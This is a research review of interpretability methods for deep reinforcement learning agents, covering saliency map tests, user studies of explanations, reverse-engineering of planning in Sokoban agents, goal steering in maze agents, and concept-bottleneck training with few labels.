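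The researchers first replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it a great deal. Maps from the blurring method changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the agent's decision most directly. The maps depended much more on the learned weights when the researchers counted only the change in the chosen action's score. This fits the example above, in which the formula adds up changes in all the scores, whether or not they affect the choice.

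They also hid the whole frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a map is faithful, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. The table shows the results for the action's advantage, averaged over 1,000 states. Higher is better, and the baseline is a map of random numbers.

| Game | Hidden with black: best method | Hidden with black: random map | Hidden with noise: best method | Hidden with noise: random map |
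|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.85 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

When the test used black, the best method easily beat the random map. In three of the games that method was SARFA, which looks for regions that affect the chosen action in particular. When the test used noise, the random map matched or slightly beat every method in two games. The researchers had already tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find good ones.

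When the methods used grey patches or noise to make their maps, their scores rose on the noise test but fell to about the level of a random map on the black test. So each map shows how the agent reacts to one kind of damage to the picture. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the same sensitivity to the kind of damage in medical imaging, so the problem isn't limited to reinforcement learning. Interventions on the network's internal activity don't involve hiding pixels, but they have other difficulties.

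Defenders of saliency maps usually say they are good for forming hypotheses, and Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend this use. For example, maps made by Greydanus and colleagues suggested that some weak Ms. Pacman agents weren't tracking the ghosts. This led them to look at the game's rewards, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty. The map didn't have to be very faithful to be useful, because they could check the reward directly. The defence works only if someone checks the hypotheses, and the survey of 46 claims suggests that people rarely did. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps on these agents as mainly exploratory, and proposes more systematic measurements.

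### What people can do with an explanation

Early user studies were mildly encouraging. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on hint pixels, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose correctly rose from 35.5% with plain videos to 58.1% with saliency maps. But everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain may have come from watching twice. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves no better with maps that highlighted whole objects than with ordinary screenshots.

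Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a larger study in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. It used a simple strategy game in which the agent, a tank, must attack one of four quadrants at each turn. The 124 participants, none of them computer science students, saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or, in the control group, neither. Reward bars split the future reward the agent predicts for each action into types, such as points for damaging enemy forts and penalties for damaging friendly ones. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's move, then saw its actual move and their group's explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked.

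Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group. The reward bars also helped some people find a real flaw. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and its forecasts still included penalties for this after the random moves had stopped. Eight participants noticed that the agent gave too much weight to the risk of hurting its friends, and all eight had seen reward bars.

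None of the explanations made people reliably better at predicting the next move, and no group improved with practice. On four of the decisions, at least 75% of the control group was right without help. On the least intuitive decisions, all four groups did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. On three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

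Olson, Khanna and colleagues got a much stronger result on a different task in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). A counterfactual explanation shows a slightly altered situation in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents with similar scores, one of which couldn't see its own ship. They had to try several kinds of blindness to find one that people couldn't spot by watching the agent play.

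Thirty people watched two agents, one of them flawed, and then studied 20 counterfactual images. The share who identified the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%. Nobody correctly named the flaw before seeing the images, and 60% did afterwards. Another 30 people instead saw real game frames in which the agent had taken a different action, and their success rate at identifying the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%. That drop could be due to chance ($p = 0.14$), but the real frames clearly didn't help much.

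*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people recognise an agent's strategy. The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents on different rewards, so that one mainly went after blue ghosts, one went after power pills and one avoided ghosts. Participants saw five typical situations for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to it. They could score up to three points in total. The average score was 0.8 without explanations, 1.18 with counterfactuals from Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL.

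This understanding didn't help people choose which agent should play for them. The researchers suggest that people also need to know the game to choose well. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but in Pac-Man an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

Towers and colleagues made the agent's goal itself the question. Their four Ms. Pacman agents were rewarded for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. Each of 100 participants tried to identify the goal from four kinds of explanation, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

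- Videos of what the agent did after similar moments in training: 53.0%
- Forecasts of the rewards over the next 40 steps: 34.9%
- A sentence naming the next action: 28.7%
- SARFA saliency maps: 22.5%

The two best explanations show something about the agent's future, where its goal is easiest to see. Even so, the forecasts worked mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, people's accuracy was close to chance.

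Other studies report more favourable results. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about a simulated search-and-rescue team more accurately when the explanation covered how the agents' tasks depended on each other. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports better quiz scores and high trust ratings for diagrams of causes and effects in a game, but calls its evidence exploratory.

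The studies suggest that explanations help most with identifying which objects an agent uses or ignores. There is weaker evidence that they help with predicting an agent's moves or choosing between agents, which are closer to what someone deploying an agent has to do.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Olson and colleagues' counterfactual images helped 90% of people find the flawed agent, but images of this kind were usually inaccurate when tested. *GANterfactual-RL* fed them back to the same two Space Invaders agents, which took the action that the image was meant to produce only 17% to 18% of the time.

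People could still learn from these images by noticing what stayed the same. The method tended to change only the things that affected the agent. The flawed agent couldn't see its ship, so the ship never moved in its counterfactuals. Participants could notice this whether or not the new image would really have changed the agent's action. The agent had taken the other action in every real frame, but those frames often differed from the original in so many ways that people couldn't tell which difference mattered.

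Reward bars are another case of an accurate explanation that can be hard to use. Anderson and colleagues' agent added up its separate forecasts and took the action with the highest total,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

so the bars showed the numbers that determined its choice. People still struggled when they had to combine the bars with several saliency maps.

SARFA did well in Huber and colleagues' computer test with black patches, but people who saw its maps did slightly worse than guessing in the goal study. For every goal, their most common answer was wrong. The two studies used different agents, and a map of what affects the next action may contain too little about the goal. Towers and colleagues point out that people can use such a map only if they and the network treat the same features as important for a given goal. Someone who sees a ghost highlighted on the map has to guess whether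 the agent is chasing it or running away.

An explanation can also be convincing and false. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain three agents in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. A second copy of the language model turned each explanation into five predictions of what the agent would do if the situation changed in a specified way, and the researchers ran the agent to check them. The explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions were right. Giving the explainer saliency scores and other standard tools raised this to 17% or 18%.

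The faithfulness score rose to 46% when the explainer had to test each of its claims on the agent and drop those that failed. Asking it to reflect on its draft without testing anything left the score at 18%. The 46% is probably somewhat inflated, because the explainer tested its claims with the same kind of edit that the researchers used to score them.

Kim and colleagues also tried their methods on three standard prediction tasks, including diabetes and credit risk. A language model that never consulted the system it was explaining scored 74%, higher than any other method, where guessing would score 50%. It could predict what a sensible system would do, and the systems mostly behaved that way. A plausible explanation can therefore pass a faithfulness test when the system behaves as people expect, so the test becomes informative when the system behaves unexpectedly.

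People's own sense of understanding can also be misleading. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, participants without explanations were significantly more satisfied than those with Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals, despite scoring lower. In the goal study, people who read a sentence about the next action and felt "very confident" gave 48 answers, of which 20.8% were right. High trust ratings like those in *CausalXRL* are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

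### What the tests cost

Computer tests mostly use machine time. Huber and colleagues chose settings that took at most three seconds per map, so 4,000 maps take under three and a half hours per method, not counting tuning and scoring. Kim and colleagues' explainer used about 38,700 tokens (pieces of text) per question, compared with 6,000 for a simpler version with tools but no required checks. People still have to prepare the tests by building a game whose state researchers can edit, as ToyBox's developers did, and deciding which edits make sense. Atrey and colleagues also formulated and checked each claim by hand.

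User studies cost much more per result. Anderson and colleagues booked each of their 124 participants for two hours and paid them $20 each, a total of 248 hours and $2,480, not counting the researchers' time. Two researchers then had to agree on how to code the written answers. Online studies are cheaper. Towers and colleagues paid participants £5 each for a survey with a median time of 14 minutes, but a survey that short had room for only four questions per explanation, and some participants said the task or the explanations were confusing. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), where people watched agents during training, the questionnaire took a median of 57 minutes and participants received an average of £10.42.

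User studies need many more participants to detect small effects. *GANterfactual-RL* planned for 28 people per group, which is enough to detect a fairly large difference most of the time. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference half as large would take about 112 people per group. Researchers can rerun a computer test on each new agent, but a user study needs new participants because the old ones have already learned what to look for.

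## What can be learned by opening up a finished network?

Researchers can also record a trained network's internal activity and change parts of it while the agent plays. They have made the most progress with agents that play Sokoban, in which each level requires the agent to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The agent can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Good play therefore seems to need planning, but these agents are model-free, which means nobody gave them a simulator of the game or a routine for searching through possible moves.

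The agents might have learned to plan anyway, or they might rely on a large stock of learned reactions. To find out, Bush and colleagues needed a definition of planning that didn't require a simulator. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their outcomes, and chooses its moves based on those sequences.

### Finding a plan in the network

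A move in Sokoban affects only squares close to the agent, so the researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They picked two concepts for each square: the direction of the next box push, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, with "never" as a possible value for both. Both concepts are about the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of the agent's play and tested them on another 1,000.

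A layer has 32 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers at the square in question. Larger probes read the 3 by 3 patch centered on that square, so they have 1,440 weights instead of 160.

The agent leaves many squares untouched, so a probe could be accurate just by always answering "never". The researchers therefore scored each class $k$ by

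$$F1_k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}$$

where $P_k$ is the share of the probe's "$k$" answers that are right and $R_k$ is the share of the true $k$ squares that it finds. They then took the plain average over the five classes, called macro F1. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19.

On this measure, the comparison probes on the raw board improved a lot when they could also read the neighbouring squares, but the probes on the network's activity improved very little. The network therefore seems to keep most of its information about a square at that square's own position.

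The researchers could therefore draw the probes' outputs on the board as arrows. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. Early in an episode, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent started with a direct route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box was heading for.

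These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and the researchers describe them as qualitative. In a more systematic test, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates before its first move. The probes' scores rose over those updates. The score measures how well the plan matches what the agent does later. Bush and colleagues take it as a measure of the plan's quality, but the score would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. However, agents of this design also solve more levels when they get extra time, as we'd expect if they were using the time to search.

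### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. In some levels, the agent has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, and in others it has to push a box to a target. The agent normally takes the short route, and the researchers wanted to make it solve the level by the long one.

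A probe's weights for a class, $w_k$, also give a direction in which to push the network's activity. To make the network represent a square $(x,y)$ as class $k$, the researchers added those weights to its activity there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route at every step. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route until the agent had gone that way. As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar overall size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, averaged over five sets of weights, with the standard deviation across the sets.

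| Layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random control | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The trained probes did better than the random controls in every comparison, but the controls still worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five random sets worked 27.8% of the time on average, with a spread of 37.9 points, so at least one must have worked more than 60% of the time. This may be because the levels have only two routes, so any change that stops the agent from taking the short one without otherwise disrupting its behavior will make it take the long one.

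The best evidence in the table is probably the result for box routes in layer 3, because random weights almost never worked there and the trained probe worked 80.6% of the time. The weakest is the result for box routes in layer 1. The test levels were also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and mirroring 25 originals.

### How the network builds its plans

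These experiments show that the agent has plans and acts on them, but not how the network computes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied that question in another network of the same design, trained for 2 billion moves. They looked at each of the network's 96 channels and tried to work out what it represented, instead of fitting probes.

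Many channels can be read on their own. In 20 of them, high activity on a square means the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction. Another 10 indicate the agent's own moves in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the agent's next move, eight mainly mark the targets, and 21 are unlabeled because nobody could find a pattern in them.

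To check this sorting, the researchers repeatedly erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the latest observation. Doing this to the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

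They also used 10,000 recorded moves to compare how well their labels and probes could make the agent take a different move. Changing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own moves, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. If so, a probe can predict an agent's behaviour very well but still poorly identify which parts of the network cause it.

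Once the researchers knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the weights between them. These weights are grouped into small tables called kernels, which determine how activity on one square affects nearby squares at the next update. The network applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. Some kernels respond to boxes and targets by activating a few squares next to them. Others, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then spread this activity one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. The kernels that turn a corner are weaker than the ones that continue straight ahead, so a plan usually runs straight until something blocks it.

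Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the plan extension kernels spread these values as they do positive ones. When a route hits a wall, the negative values cancel its activity step by step back towards the last turning point, where another route can take over. This is a form of backtracking, and it gives a mechanism for the plan changes that Bush and colleagues saw in their examples.

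Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism on cases where a planned square suddenly lost more than half its activity just after a neighbouring square turned negative. When they made the negative value positive, the planned square kept its activity in 85.1% of cases in channels for moves more than about 10 steps away, but in only 48.9% of cases in the short-term channels, which are for nearer moves. Negative values have other uses in the short-term channels, such as settling conflicts between routes. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers removed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

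### Predictions from the mechanism

An explanation this detailed should predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and this one did. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels contain no comparison of route lengths, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for each step during training. Activity spreads at a limited speed, so a short route usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the alternatives.

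The researchers therefore gave a long route a head start. In a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, they set the network's initial activity so that each route was two squares from completion. The agent took the longer one. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it took the shorter one. This was one specially built level, but the result would be very hard to get by watching the agent, because in ordinary play the two explanations nearly always predict the same move.

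Knowing the mechanism also led to a repair. The agent trained on small boards and fails on some much larger ones because a plan's activity fades as it spreads. As an invented example, suppose each square passes on 0.8 of its activity to the next. About 11% is left after 10 squares and 0.1% after 30. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the fraction to 0.96, which leaves 66% after 10 squares and 29% after 30. When the researchers multiplied the relevant kernels by 1.2, the agent solved a type of zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25 instead of 15 by 15.

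Larger factors were less reliable. In the example, a factor of 1.4 would make each square pass on 1.12, so activity would grow as it spread. The paper's main text reports that the network solved a 40 by 40 level with a factor of 1.4, but the appendix gives the factor as 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, with activity changing chaotically.

### What the Sokoban work leaves unexplained

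Taufeeque and colleagues call their account a partial reverse-engineering, and it leaves some of the agent's ordinary play unexplained. The agent sometimes saves steps by pushing one box part of the way, moving another, and then returning to the first, but the researchers can't say how or when the network decides to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

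The labels don't fully describe the channels either. The researchers used a linear model to predict each channel's activity from what was on the board and what the agent would do next. The predictions' correlation with actual activity averaged about 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since a linear model misses things like rejected routes and plans that are still forming. Even so, a label like "box moves right" summarizes what a channel does most of the time, and the channel may also do other things.

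The account seems to hold for more than one training run. An automatic labelling method found similar channels and plan extension kernels in four more networks trained from different seeds. Networks with other designs might learn something different. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without this kind of memory, and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

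### Coins, cheese and keys

CoinRun is less tidy than Sokoban because its objects move smoothly across the screen. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) grouped the activity in a hidden layer of a CoinRun agent into a small number of features. They worked out what each feature detected from the scenes that activated it most. Some features corresponded to coins, enemies or spinning saws. When the researchers edited the weights to make the agent blind to one danger, such as the saws, it began to fail mainly because of that danger. They identified much of what the agent detects, but did not find an algorithm like the one in the Sokoban agent.

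*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for an agent's goal inside its network. The agent was a mouse trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and they could draw the mouse towards other locations by changing the activity in these channels. This gave them only partial control, and one reason was that the network represented the goal in several places.

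Some maze agents use the same channels for different targets. In the game Heist, an agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) and then a gem. One trained Heist agent uses the same channels for all four targets, and the level of activity in them depends on which target comes next. In a maze where it could reach everything freely, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Raising every number in one layer by the same amount made it go to the green key first 94% of the time. A search for a "green key channel" would have failed here. The pattern was visible only in the channels' average activity over a whole episode, which changed in steps as the agent collected each item.

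The result comes from one small network, and shifting a whole layer may produce activity that never occurs in normal play. Better evidence comes from a gentler change that keeps the activity within its normal range. Setting the activity to zero in some regions of the maze reliably kept the agent out of them.

### Why these networks were easier to read

All of these networks are small enough for someone to examine an important layer channel by channel. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, could inspect all 96 channels. The networks' layout also helps a great deal. They are convolutional, which means they process each part of the image with the same weights and keep the results in roughly the same arrangement as the image. In Sokoban and the mazes, researchers can therefore lay a channel over the board and see what it marks. The channels in the second Sokoban network were often shifted by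 a square or two, though, and the researchers had to correct for this.

The ForageWorld agent is harder to interpret because its memory is a plain list of numbers without such a layout. Researchers could decode the agent's position, but they couldn't tell what any individual unit was for.

The researchers also guessed the right concepts, or something close to them. Sokoban made this easier because its rules are simple and a plan can naturally be drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues' method starts with such a guess. If their probes had failed, they would have had trouble telling whether the agent didn't plan or planned in terms nobody had thought of. Taufeeque and colleagues relied less on guessing, but they already knew from earlier probes that there was a plan to look for.

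In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for studying finished networks directly because this works on agents as they are, whereas building readability into an agent tends to limit what it can do. They suggest using this approach to find biases, edit policies and identify which agents in a group have similar roles. They do not test these uses, and they warn that post-hoc methods often have limited predictive power.

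### Are networks easier to understand than researchers thought?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader case for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who worked on the CoinRun study and is now at the AI startup Goodfire, had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. One reason for such pessimism is that many neurons seem to do several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network without enough neurons for every concept stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that's right, researchers have to untangle the network before they can study it, usually by training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

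Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the evidence. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he says that it detects a V shape common to both. He also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, even though its size and training data stayed the same. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

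This evidence comes from image classifiers and language models, not from agents that learned to act in games or mazes. Language models like these usually go through some reinforcement learning late in training, but the audits cover what each neuron responds to, not how the model chooses actions to bring about a result.

The work on game agents gives the argument mixed support. Taufeeque and colleagues did better by reading the Sokoban network's own channels than others had done with probes, as Cammarata would predict. Sparse autoencoders trained on the Heist agent also failed to find separate features for each target, so there was apparently no cleaner description to find. But the Heist channels were still hard to interpret, because their meaning depended on how active they were. And in Sokoban, after naming the channels, the researchers still had to work out how they interact. Most of the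 remaining gaps concern those interactions.

The CoinRun study gives a more specific reason to doubt that the optimism carries over. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels and found fewer interpretable features in those trained on fewer levels. They proposed that such features form only when the training data are diverse enough. Image classifiers and language models learn from very varied data, but many game agents see thousands of versions of the same few situations. If the proposal is right, these agents could be harder to interpret than much larger language models.

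Others doubt the argument even for the models it covers. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and that Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. These objections are partly about what counts as understanding, since someone could name nearly every neuron in a network and still be unable to predict what it will do.

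testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a more testable objection. The pseudonymous author asks which texts Goodfire used, and proposes checking whether explanations of neurons still work on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. The equivalent for a game agent would be to label its channels on ordinary levels and then use those labels to predict what it does when the coin has moved.

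## Where does the human effort go?

The Sokoban results took a lot of human work. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts the agent might use and build levels by hand to test them. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 96 channels and could not label 21 of them. Projects like these require people to choose concepts, label situations, build test cases, read the results and check them. A method that reduces the work of one task often does not reduce the others.

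### From the first concept to the last check

Someone who knows the task has to choose the concepts. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained small teams of robots to play tag, with defenders keeping attackers away from a goal. Their concepts, such as whether an opponent was close enough to tag and which opponent to chase, came from knowledge of the game. Most of those concepts would be useless in Door Key. *CDE* (2025) notes that several concept-based methods require people to define the concepts in advance, even though the right ones may differ between environments.

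Most of the human effort in an early study of Atari agents went into labelling game states and interpreting them. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the last hidden layer of deep Q-networks in 120,000 game states, which gave them 512 numbers per state. They then used t-SNE to plot each state as a point, with similar activity close together. The points formed clusters, but the map didn't show what the states in a cluster had in common. For each game, the researchers wrote code to extract facts such as the player's position and the number of lives left. They coloured the points by these facts, looked at the game screens behind them and worked out what each cluster meant. The last step of their procedure was to analyse the policy manually. They found the hand-made features very powerful, but said the drawback was the manual work.

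Manual annotation of one t-SNE map may not carry over to the next. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, found that a map changed drastically when they halved the number of states or changed the random seed. They built the clustering into the agent's training, which gave stable maps without manual annotation. But they still needed people to check the clusters, and hired 15 evaluators to watch clips and rate how coherent each cluster was. Most of the average ratings were above 4 out of 5. This shows that the clusters made sense to people, but not that the agent used them to choose actions.

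Computers can do more of the work of checking whether concepts affect actions. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent that plays the board game Go by assigning each position to a concept. The researchers overrode the assigned concept 2,500 times and counted how often the move changed. They also replaced the moves linked to each concept with random legal ones. This lowered the agent's win rate by 9.4 points for the most common concept, which covered 33.0% of positions. For another concept, which covered 15.4%, the win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%. Someone who studied only the most common concept to save time would have missed one with a larger effect on the win rate.

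Test cases are harder to automate because somebody has to think of a situation in which two explanations predict different behaviour. The CoinRun researchers did this by making the end wall permeable.

### Why a concept bottleneck needs so many labels

A concept bottleneck splits the policy into two functions:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The function $g$ turns the state into concept values, and $f$ turns those values into an action. In Door Key, $g$ could take a picture of the grid and output the positions of the agent, key and door, and whether the door is open. Since $f$ receives nothing else, a person can read every input to the decision and correct any that are wrong. Zabounidis and colleagues also tried a version with a side channel that gives $f$ other information. They expected this to make the agent less interpretable, because $f$ could then rely less on the concepts.

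Training has to make the agent good at the task while keeping the concept values accurate. The usual method minimises a combined loss,

$$L = L^{\text{RL}} + \lambda_C L^{C}$$

where $L^{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $L^{C}$ measures how far $g$'s outputs are from the true concept values, and $\lambda_C$ sets how much those errors count. Computing $L^{C}$ takes labels. Zabounidis and colleagues assumed that an oracle, a source of correct answers, could supply them for every observation.

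Labelling one batch of states at the start is risky because the agent keeps reaching new situations. If all the labels come from early in training, when the Door Key agent is still in the first room, $g$ has hardly any examples of an open door. Later it has to describe scenes unlike those it trained on, and $f$ receives its mistakes as input.

### Getting by with a few hundred labels

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, set out to train such agents on a fixed budget of labels. Their method combines three steps:

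1. **Iterative training.** Divide the labels between several rounds. In each round, let the current agent play, label some of the states it reaches and train $g$ on all the labels so far. Then freeze $g$ and train $f$ by reinforcement learning. Later labels come from a better agent, which visits different states.
2. **Decorrelated samples.** Consecutive states are nearly identical, so keep each one as a candidate for labelling with only a small probability, which was 10% in Door Key.
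3. **Labelling where models disagree.** Train five separate concept predictors on the existing labels, then label the candidates on which they disagree most.

For a concept with a few possible values, the disagreement score is

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} [\tilde g_i(s) = c]$$

where $N$ is the number of predictors and the sum counts those that give the answer $c$. If three of the five answer "open" and two answer "closed", the score is 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and a label would probably add little. In Door Key, the method ran two rounds of 150 labels, each chosen from 1,500 candidates.

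The table compares LICORICE with the method of Zabounidis and colleagues, which Ye and colleagues adapted to single agents. Each reward is a percentage of what an agent earned when given the true concept values.

| Task | Labels: earlier method | Labels: LICORICE | Reward: earlier method | Reward: LICORICE | Wrong concept values: LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 100% | not a percentage |
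| Door Key | 4 million | 300 | 100% | 99% | 5% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 97% | 99% | 0% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Much of this saving comes from not labelling every state. In Door Key, 300 labels on randomly picked states were enough for 89% of the maximum reward, although 27% of the concept values were wrong. Using all 300 labels on the first states the agent visited gave only 46%.

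The value of each step depends on the task. With a single round of labelling, the CartPole agent's reward fell to 53%. The Door Key agent still earned 99%, although its concept errors rose from 5% to 9%. Decorrelating the samples mattered more in Door Key, where leaving it out cut the reward to 78%.

High reward doesn't guarantee accurate concepts. With 1,000 labels in Pong, the agent earned 99% of the maximum reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Some of these were probably near misses, since each concept had between 88 and 704 possible values and only an exact match counted. But $f$ can learn to act well on any concept output that carries useful information, even if the output doesn't match the concept's name. Someone who reads "ball position" in the bottleneck could be badly misled about where the agent locates the ball.

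### What a label costs

If a label takes 10 seconds, the earlier method's 4 million labels for Door Key would take about 11,100 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. LICORICE's 300 labels would take 50 minutes. However, each label covers all 12 of Door Key's concepts for one state, so at 10 seconds per concept, the 300 labels would take 10 hours.

No person made any of these labels. Ye and colleagues call them human annotation, but they took them from the source code of the three simpler games and from the game's memory in Boxing and Pong. The experiments therefore show how few accurate labels the method needs, but not how well it copes with tired annotators or with people who disagree. (The researchers also tried GPT-4o as the labeller, with mixed results.)

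A real annotator would also have to be on call during training. The Door Key method asks for labels in batches of up to 20 and retrains its five predictors before choosing the next batch, so the 50 minutes would be spread over part of a run lasting up to nine hours. Each new run also picks its own states. The researchers found their label budgets by raising them until the agent reached 99% of the maximum reward, so someone with a new task wouldn't know the right number in advance.

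The same approach may help outside games. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies it to models that predict which of two responses people will prefer. People provide only the labels expected to be most informative, because labelling every concept for every pair of responses would take too much work.

### Choosing the concepts automatically

LICORICE starts with a list of concepts that somebody has already chosen, and Ye and colleagues call designing such lists an open challenge. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes the usual approach as trial and error, in which practitioners pick some concepts, train an agent, see how well it does and revise the list. Trying every combination is impractical. One task in the paper, a grid with a key and a door, has 44 candidate concepts, and there are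 about 7.7 billion ways to choose 11 of them.

Their criterion is that a concept matters if the agent would otherwise confuse states that call for different actions. Suppose the agent is facing a locked door, with the key in one state and without it in another. If every chosen concept has the same value in both states, $f$ gets identical inputs and can't treat them differently. The researchers measure how much such a confusion matters by the largest difference in action values:

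$$D(s,s') = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such difference between any two states that the chosen concepts fail to separate. The best policy that uses only those concepts then satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi_c}(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy without the restriction and $\pi_c$ is the best one with it. If $\epsilon$ is 0, restricting the agent to these concepts costs nothing.

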